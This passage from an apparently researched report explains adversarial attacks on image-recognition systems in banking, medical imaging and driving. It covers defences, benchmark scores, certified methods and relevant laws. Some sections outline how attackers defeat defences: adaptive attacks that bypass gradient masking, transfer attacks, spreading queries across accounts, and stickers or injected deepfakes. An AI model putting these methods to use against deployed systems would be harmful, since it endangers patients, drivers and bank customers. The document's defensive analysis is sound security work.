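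A lack of reports is more reassuring about thefts from accounts than about stolen models, because model theft is harder to detect. A payment company will usually hear from customers whose money is missing, even if it doesn't know at first how the thief got in. If someone copies a company's model, the company still has the original and may never learn of the theft. A hospital may likewise never learn that someone altered a scan.

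A company that cannot detect attacks would report none whether or not any had happened, so poor detection is not evidence of many hidden attacks. A company can estimate how many attacks it misses by planting harmless test attacks. Suppose its staff notice 12 of 40 planted attacks, or 30%, and find six real ones over the same period. The best estimate of the true number would be 6 / 0.3, or 20. If the real attackers hid their work better than the testers did, the true number would be higher.

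## What protects deployed systems, and what does the law require?

Developers can make a network harder to fool, but no known method makes one immune. On ImageNet, the best defence in the main public ranking gets more than a third of pictures wrong when an attacker can change each pixel very slightly, and that score does not cover masks, stickers or deepfakes. Much of a product's protection therefore has to come from the system around the model. Among the main legal rules for the three fields, the European Union's AI Act is the only binding one that explicitly mentions attacks on models, and its duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The US law on medical devices and the United Nations rule on vehicles require general cybersecurity.

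### Training a network on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training process. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to each picture:

minimise over w the average of [ the maximum, over all r no larger than ε, of loss(f_w(x + r), y) ]

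Here w stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, r for the attacker's change and ε for the largest change allowed. The program takes a batch of pictures, calculates an attack on each one using the current weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The weights have then changed, so the next batch needs new attacks. If each attack takes ten steps, the program calculates eleven gradients per batch instead of the one needed in ordinary training.

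The one-layer model from the start of the report shows what this training rewards. It gave a picture a score of +1 using 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker who changed each pixel by 0.02 could lower the score by 2. Suppose another model reaches the same score using only 500 pixels, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02. The same attacker can now lower the score by only 500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the score stays positive and the answer doesn't change. But the second model doesn't use any faint clues in the other 9,500 pixels, so it may do worse on ordinary pictures.

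For a deep network, nobody can calculate the maximum inside the brackets exactly. The attack used in training finds a damaging change, but perhaps not the worst one, so training reduces a loss that may be smaller than the true worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that adversarial training therefore gives no guarantee. Researchers can only attack the finished network and count how often it fails.

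### How well adversarial training works

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models, all tested with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leading results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny pictures, 32 pixels across, in 10 and 100 categories.

| Pictures | Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
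|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 brightness steps of 255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Defences have improved steadily. A standard CIFAR-10 network in the ranking, with no defence, classifies 94.78% of ordinary pictures correctly but no attacked ones. A well-known defence published in 2018 classified 44.04% of attacked pictures correctly, and the leader in October 2020 reached 65.87%. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so researchers may have built better ones since.

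These scores are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured one network on ImageNet at 48.4% under a common 100-step attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

The scores also apply only to changes up to the stated size. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller network design for CIFAR-10 was 46.95% accurate under attack when each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps. Accuracy fell to 22.29% at 16 steps and 11.48% at 32 steps, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories.

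More training data and larger networks help models resist attacks, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%. This is partly because some of the altered images fool people too, so the original label is no longer clearly right.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

A defended network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 30 defended ImageNet models with undefended models of the same design and found that the defended ones were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate, which is about 85 extra mistakes per 1,000 pictures. The best defended ImageNet model was 12.2 points less accurate than the best undefended model of any design. A few defended models matched or slightly beat their undefended counterparts.

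Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attacks happen. The average defended ImageNet model is right on 73.12% of ordinary pictures and 46.69% of attacked ones. A matching undefended model would be right on about 81.64% of ordinary pictures and, in the worst case, on no attacked ones. If q is the share of pictures that are attacks, the two make equally many mistakes when

8.52 × (1 − q) = 46.69 × q

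which gives q ≈ 15%. By this count, the defence reduces total errors only if about one picture in six or seven is an attack. No survey or incident count suggests a rate anywhere near that for scans or road signs.

An operator may still prefer the defended model if errors caused by attackers do much more harm than ordinary errors. A bank could accept that some honest customers will have to retry if this prevents one large theft. For software that screens thousands of patients, 85 extra mistakes per 1,000 would be very hard to justify. The figures come from photographs of everyday objects, so a developer of medical or driving software would need to measure the loss of accuracy on its own task.

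### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change smaller than a stated size to a given picture can alter the model's answer, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

One way to get such a proof is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the picture by some distance never moves its list of scores by more than L times that distance. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin M, no change smaller than

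M / (L × √2)

can make the runner-up win. With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 2, the answer is safe against any change shorter than about 0.71.

This calculation is useless for an ordinary network, because each layer can enlarge a change and the simplest safe estimate of L multiplies the layers' constants together. If each of twenty layers can double a change, the estimate is about a million, and even with a margin of 10 the proof covers only changes smaller than about seven millionths. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change, and train them to produce large margins.

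*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results for this kind of network. On ImageNet, one model classified 57.0% of ordinary pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of pictures it both classified correctly and was provably safe on, was 41.2% for changes up to a length of 36/255, or about 0.141. Another model, trained to resist changes up to a length of 1, had 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with computer-generated pictures added to the training data, ordinary accuracy was 92.7% and certified accuracy was 81.7% for changes up to 0.141.

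The certified 41.2% covers only tiny changes to an image. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. A change of length 0.141 could move one of them by 36 brightness steps, or all of them by less than a tenth of a step. The RobustBench test on ImageNet allows four steps on every value, a total length of about 6.1, or 43 times as long. The certified figure is therefore a guarantee against a very weak attacker, not the stronger one against which the 62.12% was measured.

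In randomised smoothing, the software instead makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes a vote among the model's answers. A small change to the original cannot shift the vote much, so a large majority proves, with high probability, that no change below a certain size can alter the result. But with 1,000 copies, each answer takes 1,000 times as much computing, and a car with a fraction of a second to react may not have time for that. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks these two methods as the current leaders for this measure of distance.

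Verification methods can check an existing network exactly, but they are too slow to check a large one in real time. Brau and colleagues add that the attention layers in many newer models have no Lipschitz constant, and that they know of no such model certified for input changes as large as those convolutional networks can handle.

A certificate also proves only that an answer is stable. If a network confidently misses a tumour, its certificate guarantees that the network will still miss the tumour when the scan changes slightly.

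### Why published defences failed

Developers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence can design a new attack to defeat it. By 2020, RobustBench had tested four published defences that scored between 0% and 1.35% on CIFAR-10, little or no better than no defence. The ten detection methods and 13 defences described earlier failed for the same general reason.

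Many of these defences hid the gradient without removing the errors. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to black or white before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack can't use it. But the attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient, then test whether the resulting change still works with rounding. A transfer attack from a model without rounding may also work.

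Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, tried a defence of this kind on handwritten digits, turning pixels above 30% brightness white and the rest black. The network got 91% of the digits right when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 5% when the limit was 0.3. The smaller change left dark background pixels below the threshold, so the defence turned them back to black, but the larger one pushed many of them over it, and the defence turned them fully white. The mechanism is clear, although this was a small test by one person, and digits are far simpler than photographs.

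Goel also trained a second network to flag altered pictures. The combined system got 83% right against the fast gradient sign method, but only 60% against a multi-step attack, which the second network flagged half the time. Neither attack was designed to evade the second network. An attacker who knew about it could calculate a change that fooled both networks, so accuracy against such an attacker may be lower than 60%.

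A fair test therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and time to adapt. Adapting doesn't help against a certified defence when changes stay within its limit, because the proof holds whatever the attacker knows.

### Pixel limits, masks and stickers

A limit on pixel changes describes an attacker who edits a whole picture slightly, but someone with a sticker can change a small area as much as they like. Suppose a sticker fills 20 by 20 pixels of a car's camera image and changes each of the 1,200 colour values there by half the full range. The length of the change is √(1,200 × 0.5²), or about 17 times the larger of Hu and colleagues' two limits. Each colour value changes by about 128 brightness steps, compared with the 4 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet.

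A high score on tests with small image changes is not evidence that a network can withstand stickers. The training used to achieve that score might help, since it discourages reliance on faint patterns, but a developer would have to test the network with stickers to find out. Researchers have also made certified defences against patches, but each assumes a maximum patch size, which an attacker may exceed.

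Some attacks have no sensible pixel limit. A deepfake of a bank customer or a scan with an added tumour can succeed even when the network is stable and gives the right answer for the picture it receives. The bank needs liveness detection and a trustworthy camera feed, and the hospital needs to know that nobody has altered the scan. A pixel limit also doesn't cover shifting or rotating the picture.

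In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) consider both kinds of defence less practical for real-time driving because they require a lot of computation and protect only against specific attacks.

### Protecting the data, the files and the inputs

A developer can make poisoning harder by recording where each training example came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. If a contributor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can remove that person's examples and retrain the model. These records make an investigation possible, but they do not expose a poisoned example by themselves, especially one with a plausible label. The same applies to records of ready-made models from other suppliers.

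Once the model is finished, the operator can protect the file with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code. Tsai and colleagues had a small research vehicle repeatedly calculate the hash of its perception software and compare it with a trusted value to detect tampering. A hash does not detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer recorded the trusted value, and it does not prevent attacks that leave the file unchanged, such as putting a sticker on a road sign.

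Hospitals can protect scans in a similar way. If the scanner adds a digital signature to each scan, the archive and the AI software can check that nobody has changed it since. This would stop an intruder on the hospital network from adding a fake tumour to a scan unnoticed, provided the intruder did not control the scanner's computer. It would not stop a dermatologist from photographing a mole at a misleading angle, because the image would already be misleading when it was signed.

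Limits on access make black-box attacks harder. A service can restrict the number of queries, return answers without exact probabilities, and suspend accounts that send long series of nearly identical pictures. An attacker may still spread queries over many accounts or prepare a transfer attack on another model. In a car, access limits protect the model's files, but they don't prevent an attacker from placing misleading objects or markings in the camera's view.

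### Monitoring and fallback

An operator can also monitor a product for unusual behaviour. In Tsai and colleagues' design, software learns a model of normal driving, scores how abnormal each new situation is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the perception software appears compromised, a separate, trusted version takes over. The team tested the design on the research vehicle against altered software and an attack that blinded a depth camera.

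The threshold has to balance missed attacks against false alarms. If a car runs ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would interrupt the drive three or four times an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce the interruptions but give a real attack more time.

A fallback also needs to differ from the main system. If the two use similar networks and the same camera, one sticker may fool both. Tsai and colleagues note that extra sensors of the same type do not help against someone who knows how to attack that type. Combining different types of sensors can help, as can a car's memory of signs, but only against some attacks.

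A bank that uses face checks can delay a suspicious payment and ask for other evidence, but a car approaching a crossing has no time for further checks. Pulling over can itself be dangerous, as the Cruise accident showed.

### Outside testers and updates

Outside testers can find weaknesses that developers missed, but only if they are allowed to attack the whole product. A supplier that lets them test only the matching network won't learn whether its app accepts fake video. The German face-check supplier described earlier had passed a standard test for photos and masks, but injected deepfakes still got through. A useful test should therefore include simple tricks, such as tape or a replaced camera feed, as well as patterns calculated to fool the network.

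If testers try one attack 30 times and it never succeeds, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The result also doesn't cover attacks they didn't try.

A developer who finds a weakness may have to retrain the network. Because retraining can change the network's answers on other inputs, the developer then has to repeat the old tests as well as the new one. The update helps only if customers install it. In the meantime, the operator may be able to restrict use, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways.

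### Legal duties compared

The table gives the main rules for the three fields.

| Rule | Does it name attacks on models? | What does it require? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Measures against them "where appropriate", with no set test | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US device-security law, section 524B | No | General cybersecurity for connected medical devices | Applications since 29 March 2023 |
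| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Yes | Nothing binding, but recommends addressing them | Published January 2025 |
| UN Regulation 155 | No | General cybersecurity for vehicles, with tests of the carmaker's measures | In the EU, new types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |

Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to the attacks in a list reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya: poisoning of training data or of ready-made components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

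The duty is binding, but Lewis Silkin, another law firm, notes that the measures need only suit the risks and circumstances. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy under attack and names no method such as adversarial training. Another part of the Act requires suppliers to test high-risk systems, and the guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists robustness test reports among the evidence of compliance. A supplier that has never tried to attack its model would struggle to show that it met the duty, but two suppliers could run very different tests and both claim to comply.

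Technical standards could narrow that gap. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the legal text and want their analysis to inform the standards and benchmarks that the Act calls for. But the RobustBench scores suggest that if a standard required high accuracy under small pixel changes, suppliers might give up some accuracy on unaltered images to resist an attack that criminals rarely use.

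Suppliers have more time to prepare than the original EU AI Act gave them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, and the changes are already in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, says the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Act also covers suppliers outside the EU that sell there. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities have a separate deadline.

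### Which face recognition systems does Article 15 cover?

Software that identifies people at a distance, such as the software police use to search surveillance video, is on the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply to it from 2 December 2027. The Act bans some uses, including most live identification by police in public places.

The list leaves out systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, which would normally include a phone's face unlock and a bank's one-to-one face check. Article 15 therefore doesn't cover the kind of product that criminals are known to have fooled. Banks in the EU must still follow general rules on digital security in finance, but those rules don't set a minimum standard for detecting deepfakes.

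The exception makes sense if the main concern is surveillance, because people have usually agreed to be verified. The priorities are odd for security, because there is much stronger evidence of real attacks on banks' identity checks than on police searches.

### Medical devices

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside assessor, as most software that helps diagnose patients from scans does. Under the Act's original scheme, Article 15 applies directly to these devices. The requirements for AI in products take effect on 2 August 2028. EU medical device law already requires protection against unauthorised access, but it does not mention adversarial examples.

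US law has required security information for connected medical devices since 2023. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates, and list the software components in the device.

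Those duties would help against an intruder altering scans or replacing a model file. They do not specifically require anyone to test whether a small change to a scan makes the network give a wrong result. The FDA's general guidance on device security recommends analysing threats and having testers try to break in, and a manufacturer could include the model in both.

The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific, listing data poisoning, model evasion and model stealing among the threats that manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance is not law, so manufacturers may show that a device is secure in another way, but they have a strong reason to follow the guidance because the FDA decides on their applications.

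The 2023 law also does not apply to many older products. The FDA had authorised half of the 1,614 AI devices on its list by October 2023, and manufacturers probably applied for most of those before the law took effect. A manufacturer has to meet the newer requirements when it submits a changed version for authorisation.

### Vehicles

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to motor vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Carmakers will therefore not necessarily have to meet Article 15 from the August 2028 date.

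The binding security rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, which the EU and several other markets apply. A carmaker must have an organised process for managing cybersecurity, which an approval authority inspects and certifies for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the carmaker must assess the risks, protect against them and test whether the protections work. It must also monitor for attacks after sale and report to the authority at least once a year.

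An annex to the regulation lists threats that carmakers must consider, such as false messages, malicious updates and stolen encryption keys. The entry closest to a perception attack covers manipulating the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The list does not mention adversarial examples or altered road signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting a vehicle's electrical and electronic components from threats, and tape on a road sign does not touch those components. Carmakers must also consider other relevant risks, so an authority could ask about the tape, but the text does not clearly require carmakers to test for it.

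The United States does not apply UN Regulation 155. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity advice is voluntary, but it is more explicit than the UN rule in asking manufacturers to consider altered road signs, false lidar signals, blinded cameras and inputs that cause machine-learning errors. If an attack exposed a safety defect in cars already in use, the agency could order a recall, but no federal rule requires a carmaker to test its cars against such attacks before selling them.
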